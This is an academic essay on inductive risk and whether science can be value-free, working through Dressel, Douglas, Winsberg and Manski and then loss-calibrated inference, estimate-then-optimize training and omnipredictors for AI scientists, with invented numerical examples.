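These difficulties may come from human limitations rather than from research itself. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, tests this by imagining a Bayesian scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts advancing science ahead of every other aim. Rudner's argument was also about an idealized "scientist qua scientist", so it should apply to Dressel's scientist.

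The scientist has to decide, for example, whether to use a certain model in a study. There are four possible results: using the model and getting true findings (truth), using it and getting false ones (error), and passing over a model that would have given true findings (missed truth) or false ones (averted error). Each may have consequences for science, such as opening a new line of research, and for the world outside it, such as better or worse regulation. The scientist should use the model if the credence that its findings would be true exceeds

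*t* = [U(averted error) − U(error)] ÷ [U(averted error) − U(error) + U(truth) − U(missed truth)],

where each U is the expected utility of everything that might follow from that result. This is the evidential threshold from before, with the benefits of being right written out as well as the costs of being wrong.

Dressel weights scientific consequences by a number *T* between 0 and 1, and consequences outside science by 1 − *T*. At *T* = 1 the scientist considers only scientific consequences, as the value-free ideal recommends. The utilities below are invented.

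| Result | For science | Outside science | Both, at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Error | −10 | −90 | −50 |
| Missed truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averted error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, at *T* = 1 and 50/60, or about 0.83, at *T* = 0.5. A scientist with a credence of 0.7 should use the model at *T* = 1 but not at *T* = 0.5.

Dressel thinks nothing forces the ideal scientist to move away from *T* = 1. Ethical or social values might still influence the scientific utilities, since people disagree about what good science is. They might also influence the credence. How probable it is that a climate model will estimate climate impacts well depends on what counts as an impact, which in turn depends on which goods people want to protect. Dressel grants both points, but says that once someone has settled these general aims, the scientist can make each particular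 decision without further value judgments.

Dressel also considers whether choosing *T* = 1 is itself a value judgment, because it implies that ignoring harm outside science is acceptable. He distinguishes ignoring harm from bringing it about. A funding agency is allowed to ignore what a rejection will do to an applicant's career, but not to set out to damage it. In his view, the choice implies only that scientists may follow the value-free ideal, which anyone who accepts the ideal already believes.

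Accepting this defense means conceding a good deal about separation, because someone has to settle the general aims before the ideal scientist starts work. An AI scientist's developers or training data may have settled them without its users knowing. Dressel also advises supporters of Rudner not to rely on values hidden in credences. He says any such values would affect even findings that are almost certain and could hurt nobody, so they don't come from inductive risk. He may well be right, but a user who wants a credence free of other people's values has the same problem wherever the values came from.

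Dressel gives a different answer to the question of whether the ideal scientist *should* ever consider non-epistemic values. Suppose the credence in the example above is exactly 0.5, so using the model and leaving it alone are equally good for science. Outside science, using it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40. The scientist could toss a coin, but Dressel thinks the scientist should leave the model alone, because it would be irrational and blameworthy to pass up a benefit that can be had without any loss to science.

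Exact ties are rare, but Dressel argues that near ties are common in young fields and wherever scientists can't justify a precise probability. If the evidence supports no more precise credence than 0.45 to 0.55, the model's expected value for science is between −1 and 1, and a scientist can't tell on scientific grounds whether it is worth using.

When one option is clearly better for science, however, Dressel holds that the ideal scientist must take it. With a credence of 0.7, using the model has an expected utility of 4 for science and −20 for everyone else, but the ideal scientist still uses it. This follows from the stipulation that the ideal scientist puts science first, so it does little to show whether anyone should want such a scientist. Dressel allows that real scientists may sometimes have reason to do otherwise.

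He also denies that a scientist who considers social consequences is thinking wishfully. Inferring that something is so solely from the premise that it ought to be would be a fallacy, but the decision to use a model also rests on how likely the findings are to be true and what would probably follow from them, not only on premises about harm. In the notation used so far, the losses change the threshold *t* but not the credence, as is supposed to happen with Jeffrey's users.

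### From tissue slides to climate models

The most influential case study of earlier steps in research is Douglas's 2000 paper on dioxin. Besides choosing a significance level, scientists who test dioxin on rats have to classify what they observe. Pathologists examine slides of the rats' liver tissue and judge whether each shows a malignant tumor, a benign one or none. Some slides are borderline, and pathologists had disagreed about how to read them. Calling the borderline slides malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous and favors stricter regulation, while calling them benign does the opposite. Douglas argued that because a mistake either way has foreseeable effects on people, pathologists should consider those effects when they classify borderline slides.

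Researchers then have to extrapolate from the results to people, who encounter much smaller doses than laboratory rats do. They can use a model that assumes the risk of cancer falls in proportion to the dose, all the way down to zero, or one that assumes a threshold dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The data come from high doses, so both kinds of model may fit them and still predict different risks at the low doses that matter to regulators.

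Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 rats receive 100 units each. Twenty clearly have tumors, another 10 are borderline, and undosed rats have none. On the proportional model, a dose of 1 unit would give cancer to 2,000 people in a million if the borderline cases are benign, and to 3,000 if they are malignant. If there is a threshold at 5 units, the figure is zero. Reading the borderline slides as malignant therefore raises the proportional model's estimate by half, while the choice between models determines whether there is any risk to regulate at that dose.

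If scientists reported bounds, as Henschen suggests, the range in this example would be 0 to 3,000. That reflects the uncertainty honestly, but a regulator could do little with it. Hicks and colleagues point out that wanting to avoid error pushes scientists to hedge, while wanting to be informative pushes them to commit themselves. Each additional uncertain step makes this trade-off worse.

A defender can treat each step as a decision under uncertainty, as in the example of the two tests, and show that values enter only through the losses. This answers the charge that method choices break the theory, but it doesn't help a user who receives the study later. If a pathologist classifies doubtful slides with one set of losses in mind and keeps only the final count, a user with different losses can't correct that count with a formula. The user would need the slides again. An AI scientist might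 store the images and reread them for each user, but it would have to do the same for every other choice that affects the answer.

Brian MacGillivray, who defends value-free risk assessment, recommends that analysts run several models, vary the uncertain parameters, and put the results into a formal decision analysis with explicit utilities. Hicks and colleagues reply that no formal method can decide for analysts which models to include, how many to run, which definitions and methods of data analysis to use, or when to stop. MacGillivray's proposal can still remove a good deal of hidden influence. If a regulator sees that the proportional model predicts 2,000 cancers and the threshold model predicts none, they at least know where the disagreement lies.

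Climate models are a harder case because many people have made choices in them over many years. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that modelers have had to set priorities, such as whether to predict global temperature or regional rainfall well, and that these priorities partly reflected what people cared about. New models inherit code and assumptions from older ones. On their account, when scientists estimate their uncertainty by comparing the models, the probabilities they reach have been affected by those values, through a history that nobody can reconstruct choice by choice.

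In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) returns to a passage he wrote in 2012 about the choices climate modelers make. He argued that nobody can defend these choices as rational without assuming some preferences about what to predict and some balance between kinds of error. Without such assumptions, most of the choices look arbitrary. He was not accusing the modelers of political motives or describing their psychology.

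The philosopher Wendy Parker replied in 2014 that this kind of argument exaggerates the influence of social values. Modelers often choose a method because the code is available, or because it is the only one they know how to implement, and neither reason reveals much about how they weigh social harms. She also thought climate scientists should rarely report precise probabilities. In a passage Dressel quotes, she writes that a person must know a lot to be justified in saying 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39. If one set of modeling priorities would lead to 0.37 and another to 0.39, a scientist who reports "between 0.3 and 0.5" will give the same answer either way.

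This reply works where different values would change a result only slightly. It fails where they would change it a great deal, as the choice of dose model does in the dioxin example, and it is weaker near the edge of a reported range. Dressel also uses the same passage from Parker to argue that near ties are common and that scientists should let non-epistemic values decide them. Coarser probabilities thus make hidden values less likely to change the report, but leave more decisions that the report can't settle. Finding out which effect matters more would require rebuilding some models under different priorities and seeing how much the results change.

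### When the evidence fixes only a range

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Charles Manski describes the methods econometricians have developed for cases where the data support only a range of probabilities. He distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with an infinite sample. A quantity is *partially identified* if the data and assumptions together rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one.

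His simplest case is missing data. In a drug trial, the overall probability of serious harm is

P(harm) = P(harm, given seen) × P(seen) + P(harm, given missing) × P(missing).

Suppose that 20 percent of the patients drop out before anyone records their outcomes, and that 5 percent of the rest suffer serious harm. The patients with known outcomes contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the overall probability of harm. The dropouts contribute between 0, if none of them were harmed, and 0.2, if all of them were. The overall probability is therefore between 0.04 and 0.24, and recruiting a million more patients won't narrow that range if a fifth of them also drop out.

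Researchers usually avoid such wide ranges by assuming that the dropouts fared no differently from everyone else, which here gives exactly 5 percent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments, because patients may leave a trial when it harms them. A weaker assumption, that dropouts are between one and three times as likely to suffer harm as other patients, would give a range of 5 to 7 percent. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. He recommends first reporting what the weakest assumptions support, and then what each stronger one adds.

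Reporting in these layers partly answers Hicks and colleagues' objection. Someone still has to decide which assumptions are worth considering, but a reader can see what each contributes and reject those that seem far-fetched. Manski complains that philosophers writing about inductive risk have assumed that scientists must either accept or reject a hypothesis. His complaint overlooks Jeffrey, who denied this in 1956. But Manski's proposal covers a case that Jeffrey's could not handle, in which the scientist has no single probability to report.

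Someone who has to act on a range needs a decision rule. Suppose treatment is worth 1 to each patient and serious harm is worth −5. A regulator must either approve the drug for everyone or withhold it from everyone. Manski favors *minimax regret*, in which the regulator works out the most that each option could fall short of the best choice, then picks the option with the smaller shortfall.

| Option | Value if P(harm) = 0.04 | Value if P(harm) = 0.24 | Largest regret |
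|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The regulator should approve the drug. If the loss from harm were 10 instead of 5, the value of approval could range from 0.6 to −1.4. The largest regret would then be 1.4 for approving and 0.6 for withholding, so the regulator should withhold the drug. The decision changes with the losses, as it should, while the scientists' range stays the same.

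But the decision rule also matters. A regulator who looks only at the worst outcome of each option would withhold the drug even when the loss from harm is 5, because approval might be worth −0.2 and withholding is certain to be worth 0. The two regulators have the same evidence and utilities but still disagree. So when the evidence gives only a range, separating credences from utilities isn't enough to determine a choice. Someone must also specify how cautious to be within that range, which an ordinary list of losses doesn't do.

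### Winsberg's entanglement thesis

Winsberg gives values a larger role than any of these writers do, but he stays close to Jeffrey on theory. He argues that the values scientists can't avoid are the utilities of decision theory, meaning whatever preferences an observer has to attribute to a scientist to make sense of the scientist's choices as rational. These preferences need not be thoughts in anyone's head. Winsberg agrees with the philosopher Hilary Putnam that facts and values are different things, and denies only that anyone can separate them in practice.

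In one of Winsberg's examples, a pedestrian sees a truck coming and asks a friend who is a truck expert whether it is safe to cross. To answer yes or no, the friend has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the pedestrian's life against the benefit of crossing. Jeffrey would have the friend give a probability instead. Winsberg replies that it is very hard to assign a probability without relying on values, because nobody has found the one correct logic of induction, and he cites Jeffrey's admission of "great practical difficulties". He adds in a note that Jeffrey never believed scientists could stay free of values by assigning probabilities.

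Jeffrey's paper only partly supports this reading. He did think the difficulties for his view might be fatal. But the phrase Winsberg quotes refers to the labor of applying a theory of confirmation, which Jeffrey expected to remain difficult "even if" a satisfactory theory were available. The footnote on Carnap is better evidence for Winsberg.

Winsberg's argument has five premises, given here in slightly plainer words.

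1. Values are precise degrees of preference. Saying that safety matters is not enough; one has to say how much it matters compared with other things.
2. Values need not be psychological states, and people may not know exactly what part their own values play in their decisions.
3. The relevant values concern every possible downstream benefit and harm, not just being right or wrong about a hypothesis.
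4. Values affect every decision in science, including how to represent something in a model.
5. People combine values and credences in ways that they don't fully know themselves.

He calls the last premise the *entanglement thesis* and extends it to observers. Someone who sees a shopper choose Rice Krispies over Corn Flakes may conclude that the shopper prefers Rice Krispies, when the shopper really thinks there was a spider in the Corn Flakes. Similarly, a scientist may endorse a claim because the evidence is strong or because they give little weight to the harm an error would do. An observer would also have to know the scientist's decision rule, as the two regulators show. Winsberg infers from the five premises that nobody can give scientists a usable list of the values they should apply, or extract such a list from scientists.

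His main example is a study by Gibbs and colleagues (2021) of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. They divided drinkers by age, sex, wealth and drinking habits, and estimated how each group's purchases would respond to a price floor of 5, 10 or 15 rand per standard drink. They also had to guess how much of the lost sales homebrew would replace. Their main estimate was 30 percent, and they tried values from 0 to 100 percent. With a floor of 10 rand, the model predicted 4.4 percent less drinking and, over twenty years, 20,585 fewer deaths.

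The researchers divided the population into five wealth groups (quintiles), but they could have used ten (deciles). Suppose that the policy takes 100 rand a year from each person in the poorest tenth and leaves each person in the next tenth 100 rand better off. The average change for the poorest quintile is then zero, which hides a loss that deciles would show. Winsberg argues that a researcher who thinks it terrible to make the poorest people poorer will tend to want deciles. One who cares more about the lives saved may prefer quintiles, because evidence of a small transfer between poor groups could distract from a policy that prevents thousands of deaths.

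The second researcher's reason is a poor one by Jeffrey's standards, since it amounts to withholding information so that users will reach the right decision. A rule that scientists should publish the finest breakdown they have would exclude it. But that rule can't settle every choice, because a finer breakdown makes the estimate for each group less precise. Deciles put half as many people in each group as quintiles do, which makes the margin of error for a group about 40 percent wider, other things being equal. The researchers have to choose between seeing the poorest people separately and knowing more precisely how each group will respond. Their choice may reasonably depend on how much the poorest tenth matters to whoever will use the results.

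The model also discounts future savings, so money saved later counts for less. At a rate of 5 percent a year, 100 rand saved in twenty years is worth about 38 rand today, and at 1 percent about 82. Other philosophers had already noticed that choosing such a rate involves values. Winsberg adds that people may discount different things at different rates. Someone might oppose a policy that takes money from the poorest tenth now but accept a similar one in thirty years, when they expect fewer people to be poor. Such preferences could affect whether a researcher wants quintiles or deciles, which is one of dozens of decisions in the model.

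Scientists rarely go through such reasoning. They often use quintiles, or a 5 percent significance level, because everyone else does. Winsberg thinks that following a convention is still a choice that reflects values, because a scientist could always depart from it and would do so if enough were at stake. He disagrees with Dressel, who sees nothing significant in the judgment that a scientist may ignore consequences outside science. Winsberg's view is more convincing when the convention itself trades one error against another. Clinical trials, for example, usually allow a 5 percent chance of adopting a useless new treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a useful one. Manski points out that statistical theory gives no reason why a doctor concerned for patients should accept those figures. A researcher who follows the convention adopts its weighting of the two errors, perhaps without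 having any view about it.

The step from these premises to practical impossibility is harder to accept. The third premise makes the list of relevant values enormous, but a single decision may depend on only a few features of it. Whether to use deciles depends on which of two sums of expected utilities is larger, and people with very different values will often agree on the answer. Winsberg shows that values could change the choice between quintiles and deciles, but not how often they would or how much the predicted number of deaths would change as a result.

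The entanglement thesis also has a weak and a strong form. Winsberg says it is nearly self-evident that scientists are not *omniscient* about how their values and credences combine. He is right, but a scientist can know a good deal about the mixture without knowing it perfectly. Winsberg's own truck example, in which a friend advises a pedestrian about crossing, suggests that this may be enough. If the friend values the pedestrian's life at 1,234 times the benefit of crossing, and the pedestrian values it at 1,269 times, the pedestrian can't work out exactly what the friend would have advised with the pedestrian's values. Yet Winsberg agrees that someone who knows the adviser's values are very similar to their own can probably trust the advice.

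## Whether separation survives limited models and limited computation

The friend in Winsberg's truck example could give good advice because the pedestrian had nearly the same values. An AI scientist may have to advise people whose values differ widely, and one set of credences may not suit them all, even if nobody let values influence a choice of method. A real system can't represent every pattern in its data or finish every calculation that probability theory calls for, so some of its credences will be wrong, and which errors do the least harm depends on what its users stand to lose.

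An exact Bayesian avoids this problem. Bayes' theorem combines its prior over the possible states of the world, *p*(θ), with its likelihood model, *p*(*D* | θ), to give the posterior, its credences after seeing the data *D*:

*p*(θ | *D*) = *p*(*D* | θ) × *p*(θ) ÷ *p*(*D*).

This formula contains no losses. The agent needs them only afterwards, to choose an action, so the same posterior works for every user, including future users with losses nobody had considered. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, attribute the common practice of inferring first and deciding later to this independence. They argue that the practice can fail when the posterior is only approximate. A very small model shows why.

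### Three types of sample and two outputs

Suppose a laboratory receives three equally common types of sample. Type A is defective 5 percent of the time, type B 30 percent and type C 90 percent. The laboratory has plenty of data, but its model can output only two values, so the model has to give two of the types the same value.

Two customers use the output. A pacemaker company considers a missed defect nine times as bad as a false alarm, so by the threshold formula it flags any sample with a defect probability above 0.1. A toy company considers the two errors equally bad and flags samples above 0.5. If they knew the true rates, the pacemaker company would flag types B and C, and the toy company would flag only type C.

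The pacemaker maker therefore needs a model that separates A from B and C. Such a model outputs 0.05 for A and 0.60, the average of 0.30 and 0.90, for B and C. The toy maker needs a model that separates C from A and B, with outputs of 0.90 for C and 0.175 for A and B. Both models are calibrated. For example, 60 percent of the samples that get 0.60 from the pacemaker maker's model are defective, as are 17.5 percent of those that get 0.175 from the toy maker's model.

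Suppose a false alarm costs each customer 1. The toy maker's model gives the pacemaker maker only two probabilities, 0.175 and 0.90. Both are above its threshold of 0.1, so it flags everything. Its expected cost is 0.95 on type A, 0.70 on B and 0.10 on C, an average of 0.583. With its own preferred model it passes type A, at an expected cost of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and the average falls to 0.417. If the toy maker uses the pacemaker maker's model, it flags type B needlessly, and its average cost is 0.283 instead of 0.150.

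For a calibrated output *q*, the expected Brier score is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The pacemaker maker's model scores 1/3 × 0.095 + 2/3 × 0.48 = 0.352, and the toy maker's scores 2/3 × 0.289 + 1/3 × 0.18 = 0.253. Lower scores are better, so a developer who trains on the Brier score will end up with the toy maker's model.

| Types the model separates | Outputs | Pacemaker maker's cost | Toy maker's cost | Brier score |
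|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.486 |
| A from B and C | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.283 | 0.352 |
| C from A and B | 0.175, 0.90 | 0.583 | 0.150 | 0.253 |
| All three | 0.05, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.417 | 0.150 | 0.232 |

(A model that separated B from A and C would cost each customer as much as one that separated nothing.)

Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty whatever the losses are, provided the forecaster can report any credence it has. When the model has to merge some cases, the scoring rule also determines which ones. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) uses an older result that explains why the Brier score favors the toy maker's model. Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, if each user's losses from the two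 errors add up to the same total. Users with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.30 do better with the pacemaker maker's model, and those between 0.30 and 0.90 do better with the toy maker's. The total gain in the upper range is nearly six times that in the lower.

Another strictly proper rule could give thresholds below 0.30 ten times as much weight as those above, and training on it would produce the pacemaker maker's model. Minimizing the sum of the two customers' costs would also produce that model, because the sum is 0.700 with it and 0.733 with the toy maker's. A developer who uses the Brier score because it seems neutral still favors one customer.

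With three outputs, each customer gets its lowest possible cost, and the Brier score is also at its lowest. The customers still disagree about how bad a missed defect is, but they no longer need different models.

Calibration alone can't prevent the conflict, because it doesn't require a model to tell different cases apart. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows this with two calibrated predictors, only one of which is informative. The laboratory's model would be calibrated even if it output 0.417 for every sample. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), calibration does let users act on the outputs as though they were the true probabilities. With outputs of 0.175 and 0.90, the pacemaker maker can do no better than flag everything, and it loses money because the model doesn't distinguish A from B.

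*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure of miscalibration called calibration decision loss, the most that any user with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts. Both two-output models have a calibration decision loss of zero. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that calibration matters for decisions as well as communication, because calibrated predictors lead to better decisions than miscalibrated ones that discriminate between cases equally well. The two laboratory models discriminate differently, so this argument doesn't help choose between them.

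### Calibrating inference to the loss

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues studied the same problem for posteriors that are too complicated to compute. A statistician replaces the exact posterior *p* with an approximation *q* from a manageable family, such as the normal distributions, and then acts as if *q* were correct. They measure the harm as

*d*(*p*, *q*) = (expected loss of the action *q* recommends) − (expected loss of the action *p* recommends),

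with both expectations taken under *p*. If the family contains *p*, then choosing *p* makes this zero for every loss function. If it doesn't, the best *q* may change with the loss. Standard methods instead minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that this is a special case of *d*, in which the action is to report the distribution itself and the loss is a logarithmic score.

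Their example is a nuclear plant whose operator can't be sure of its temperature. Shutting the plant down causes a moderate loss, and running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The exact posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature, but the approximation has to be a normal distribution, which has only one peak.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of the posterior is a normal peak at 300 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 5 percent is a normal peak at 400 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. If the critical temperature is 390, the exact probability of overheating is about 0.049. One standard method fits a normal curve to the large peak and gives a probability of almost zero. Another matches the mean and standard deviation of the whole posterior, 305 and 24, and gives about 0.0002. If a meltdown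 is 1,000 times as bad as a shutdown, the operator should shut the plant down whenever the probability exceeds 0.001. The operator would therefore shut it down using the exact posterior but keep it running using either approximation.

The second approximation leads to the wrong decision only if a meltdown is between about 21 and 5,000 times as bad as a shutdown. A *loss-calibrated* approximation would aim for the right decision given the operator's own losses. A normal curve centered on 350 degrees with a standard deviation of 20 would lead to that decision, because it puts the probability of overheating at 0.023. But it poorly describes the temperature, which is almost certainly far from 350.

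Loss calibration can therefore improve a system's decisions while making its beliefs harder to separate in practice from the losses it is given. If the operator states a different loss, the method may produce a different curve and so a different probability of overheating. An insurer who treated 0.023 as the system's credence would be relying on a figure fitted to the operator's loss.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their method on 100 small artificial data sets, using five cost ratios and three ranges of test cases. They scored each method from 0 (decisions as good as the exact posterior's) to 1 (the worst possible). With false negatives about five times as costly as false positives, and test cases drawn from the same range as the training data, calibrating a simple approximation to the loss improved its score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, a more accurate approximation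 that ignores losses, scored 0.0011. It had the best score in 14 of the 15 settings. In these tests a better approximation improved decisions much more than calibrating to the losses did, but the problems had only one input variable and expectation propagation was already known to suit this kind of model.

*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) later combined the two ideas, as the 2011 paper had suggested. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, added a utility-dependent penalty to a neural network's usual training objective and included an experiment with a network of restricted capacity. Both methods need the utilities during inference. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, instead corrected a network's approximate predictions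 afterwards, whatever method produced them. A developer could use such a correction to keep one approximation and adjust it for each user. This would keep values out of the original training, but different users might still get different probabilities for the same event.

### Estimating first or training for the decision

A developer who knows the losses in advance can train a model directly to make good decisions, without pursuing accurate probabilities as a separate goal. Whether this helps depends mainly on whether the model can represent the true probabilities. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. *Estimate-then-optimize* fits a probability model to the data, usually by maximum likelihood, and then finds the best decision under that model. *Integrated estimation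 and optimization* chooses the model's parameters by how well the resulting decisions would have done on the data.

A hospital pharmacy orders a drug every month. A missing dose costs 9 and a leftover dose costs 1, so the pharmacy should order just enough to cover demand in 90 percent of months. It assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is its average. The 90th percentile of this distribution is about 2.30 times the average.

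If the assumption is right, estimating first works better. The pharmacy multiplies its average past demand by 2.30. Under integrated training, it would instead choose the order that would have cost least in the past, which is roughly the 90th percentile of past demand. That percentile depends heavily on a few busy months, so it varies more from sample to sample than the scaled average. With many months of data, estimating first lowers the expected excess cost by about 41 percent.

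Now suppose demand is really uniform between 0 and 200 doses. The average is 100, so a pharmacy that estimates first orders 230, more than demand can ever reach, at an expected cost of 130 a month. Integrated training leads to the best order, 180, at an expected cost of 90. More data won't help the pharmacy that estimates first, because no exponential distribution matches a uniform one.

The integrated model recommends the right order, 180 doses, only by setting average demand at about 78, when the true average is 100. A second pharmacy that considers shortages and leftovers equally bad should order the median, which is 100. If it uses the average fitted for the first pharmacy, the model's median is 54, and ordering that many doses has a cost of about 60. If it uses the true average, the model's median is 69 and the cost is 55, which is closer to the minimum of 50. Training for the first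 pharmacy's decision has therefore made the model worse for the second.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove the general pattern for smooth problems with independent data and large samples. If the model family contains the true distribution, estimating first is no more likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of excess cost. If the family doesn't contain it, integrated training does better. They found similar trends with smaller samples in experiments on ordering stock and choosing investments. The example with three sample types isn't a smooth problem, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it shows the same pattern. The pacemaker maker gains from training its own model if there are two outputs, but not if there are three.

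### One predictor for many losses

Neither approach in that comparison suits a developer who doesn't know the users' losses and whose model can't represent the truth exactly. For this situation Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proposed judging a predictor against a benchmark. Let *C* be a class of simpler models and *L* a family of loss functions. A predictor *p* is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss *l* in *L*,

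(expected loss from acting on *p*) ≤ (expected loss of the best model in *C* for *l*) + ε,

where ε is a small allowed error. To act on *p*, a user takes roughly the action that would be best if its output were the true probability. The user doesn't need the data again. The best model in *C* may be different for each loss, while *p* has to stay the same.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such a predictor has a clear target, the probability of yes. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) notes that this one number describes everything that remains uncertain about a case. Numerical outcomes are harder. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The best guess under squared error is the mean, 0.54 (the paper gives 0.45, apparently a slip), and the best guess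 under absolute error is the median, 0.83. Knowing one of these guesses is not enough to work out the other.

Even with yes-or-no outcomes, the predictor may need to be more complex than any model in the benchmark. Gopalan and colleagues imagine cases with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in which the probability of yes is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂). A user who flags cases above 0.5 should draw the boundary at *x*₂ = *x*₁, and one who flags cases above 0.25 should draw it at *x*₂ = 3*x*₁. Each user can make the best possible decisions with a linear classifier, but the two boundaries have different slopes, so neither classifier can be adapted to replace the other.

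Their solution uses *multicalibration*, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. The algorithm starts with a coarse division of the cases and checks whether any benchmark model still helps to predict the outcome among cases that get the same output. If one does, the algorithm divides those cases further. When it stops, no user can gain much by switching to a benchmark model. In the laboratory example, the algorithm would find that samples with an output of 0.175 are defective only 5 percent of the time if they are type A, and would split type A from type B. Omniprediction thus resolves the customers' conflict by adding a third output, and can't make a two-output model serve both customers.

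The original guarantee covers convex losses that don't change too steeply, and it requires an algorithm that can find models in *C* that do somewhat better than chance. Gopalan and colleagues also show that multicalibration isn't always enough for non-convex losses or for a benchmark made by applying thresholds to the models in *C*.

Later work greatly reduced the data needed to learn an omnipredictor. Gibbs and Tibshirani consider every bounded utility function for yes-or-no outcomes. With no restriction on the benchmark, serving all of them is as hard as learning the true probabilities. If there are ten features and the true probability varies smoothly with them, halving the error may take about 4,000 times as much data. With a suitably limited benchmark, it takes about four times as much, the same as for a single loss. They also show that multicalibration needs more data than omniprediction.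 A developer needs many cases with the same output to check that output's calibration, which favors a model with few distinct outputs. But capturing patterns across the features requires many distinct outputs.

Many of the most data-efficient earlier methods produced randomized predictors, which could give two identical patients different probabilities. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a method that is just as efficient but produces a fixed predictor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the data it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so an error of 0.1 requires 100 cases. One earlier method for fixed predictors had a term that grew as 1/ε¹⁰, which is ten billion for the same error.

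An intensive-care doctor and an actuary at the same hospital may use different losses and also care about different, overlapping groups of patients. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) shows that one predictor can serve all such users with about as much data as a single task needs. The guarantee covers nearly every standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, so a developer can leave the choice of loss to the users. But the developer has to specify the groups and the benchmark before training, and so still decides which patients get a guarantee. The guarantee also allows more error for smaller groups. For a group that makes up 1 percent of patients, it allows ten times as much error as for the whole population.

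With more than two possible outcomes, the predictor needs to retain more information. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors that first reduce a case's features to a few weighted sums, or scores. It considers *matching losses*, a family of convex losses that includes the logarithmic loss used in logistic regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, one score is enough to compete with the best linear model for every such loss. This doesn't contradict the example with two linear classifiers, because its costs for false positives and false negatives aren't matching losses. For *K* outcomes, the predictor may need as many as *K* − 1 scores, and with fewer, some user can be worse off however much data there is.

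Bateni and colleagues prove that such predictors exist and can be learned, but they don't claim that learning is fast in general. Their bound on the data needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε² for two or three outcomes and as 1/ε^(*K* − 1) for more. For ten possible diagnoses and an error of 0.1, that is a factor of a billion, though nobody has shown that so much data is necessary. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) includes an impossibility result for serving all bounded proper losses at once when a system has to forecast cases one after another as they arrive. Such losses can jump at any threshold, so a fixed grid of thresholds can't represent them all.

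An omnipredictor's outputs need not be credences in the ordinary sense. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that these outputs can be wrong even on average. Suppose that half of all cases turn out positive, in a pattern that no benchmark model can detect. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 does about as well as any benchmark model. A second predictor outputs 1 for every positive case and 0.5 for the rest. None of its outputs is further from the truth than the first predictor's, so no user does worse with it. But its average output is 0.75, although only half the cases are positive, and the cases for which it outputs 0.5 are never positive.

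A user of this predictor can enter new losses and still make decisions that compare well with the benchmark, but a prediction of 0.5 can't be read as an even chance. So good decisions for many different losses don't show that a system has accurate credences. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stricter standard does require a form of calibration. Under that standard, a user's advantage over each benchmark model must be about the same on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the predictor's probabilities.

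### Whether more capable systems become more separable

These results suggest that an AI scientist's credences should depend less on anyone's losses as the system becomes more capable. A larger model can represent the truth about more problems, and more computation brings an approximate posterior closer to the exact one. This argument is sound in the limit of an exact posterior. The experiments with expectation propagation also support it, because the better approximation came closer to the right decisions at almost every cost ratio without using the losses.

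But some gains in capability may not help every user. Suppose the laboratory improves its model from one output to two by training on the Brier score. The score falls from 0.486 to 0.253, which is 92 percent of the improvement available. The toy maker's cost falls from 0.417 to 0.150, the lowest possible. The pacemaker maker's cost stays at 0.583, because it still flags everything. Only adding a third output would help it, and that would improve the Brier score by just 0.021. A developer who judged the two-output model by its average score would therefore see little room for improvement.

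Replacing a model with one that scores better can harm a user. If the laboratory had started with the model that separates A from B and C, switching to the one that separates C from A and B would improve the Brier score by 0.099 but raise the pacemaker maker's cost by 40 percent. A switch can't harm any user if the new model is calibrated and still separates every pair of cases that the old one separated, because users can ignore extra distinctions. A better average score doesn't guarantee that the new model meets these conditions.

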